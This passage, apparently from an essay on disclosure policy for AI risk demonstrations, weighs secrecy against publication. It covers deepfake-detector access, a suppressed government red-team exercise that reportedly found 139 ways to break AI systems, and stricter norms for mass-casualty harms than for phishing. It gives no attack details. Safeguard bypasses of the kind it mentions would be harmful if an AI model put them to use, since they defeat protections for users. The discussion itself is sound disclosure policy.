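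Keeping a method secret can help if someone uses the time to repair the safeguard, even though secrets usually come out eventually. If a company needs four months for the repair and the method stays private for six, the repair will be finished before the method gets out. If nobody is working on a repair, the six months only postpone the harm. Demonstrators should also keep less material, since whatever they keep may leak. The university team, for example, will have no further use for its ranking of persuasive stories once it has briefed the banks and the reviewer has checked the analysis, so it can delete the ranking then.

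Vetting tends to favour insiders. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem for deepfake detectors. Journalists and civil society groups say they need these tools, but wide access may make the tools less effective, because forgers can learn from them too. A famous newspaper will pass almost any vetting, while a small radio station in a country with frequent election fakes may not, even though it needs the tool more. Organisations that already work with such stations could vouch for them. The tool's owner could also keep the software and check a limited number of recordings on request, so that a forger couldn't submit fifty versions of a fake to find one that passes.

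Vetting still favours insiders, but refusing access to everyone outside the original team would favour them even more, and releasing everything would help the forgers.

Finally, "too dangerous to publish" can be a form of advertising. A company that says this about its own model gets the publicity of a breakthrough, and outsiders can't check whether it has one. Governments can also have other motives for secrecy. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise run under a US government programme, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems. The results never appeared, reportedly for political reasons. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the National Cyber Director told the government's own AI testing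 centre to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. National security may well justify keeping test methods secret, but a blanket halt also hides the overall results, which the public could use to judge whether the companies are doing enough.

Anyone who withholds something should state what kind of material it is, what harm they fear, which outsiders have seen it and when they will reconsider. A company that does none of this is asking for trust it hasn't earned, and journalists would do well to attribute its claim to the company rather than report it as fact.

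### Phishing and mass-casualty harms

The procedure gives different answers for these two subjects, mainly because different people have to act on the warning. Anyone with a telephone or an email account can be a target of fraud, and much of the protection depends on what they do, so they need to hear what a scam sounds like and how to respond. Hardly anyone can protect themselves against a biological weapon or a bomb in a crowded building. That protection depends on AI companies, police, health agencies and the suppliers of dangerous materials, and a demonstrator can reach most of them privately.

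Mistakes are also much easier to notice with fraud than with mass-casualty attacks. If a published script raised the FBI's yearly complaints of AI-enabled fraud by a tenth, there would be about 2,200 more, and investigators might recognise the wording. If a publication doubled the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 99% to 98%. The demonstrator would almost certainly see no attack and would conclude that publishing had been safe.

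For phishing and voice fraud, demonstrators should by default publish results, short samples and advice, but withhold scripts, ways to bypass safeguards and working tools. A majority of reviewers can settle doubtful cases, and the demonstrator can correct a mistake later. For mass-casualty harms, the public version should rarely include more than the overall result and the design of the test, and one well-informed reviewer's objection to a component should be enough to keep it out. This veto will sometimes block material that would have done good, but the demonstrator can still share it in a private briefing with the people who need it.

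"It's already public" is also a weaker defence when the subject is more dangerous. The plans in GAO's test contained only old information, but a demonstrator who publishes one saves the next person the few hours it took to get.
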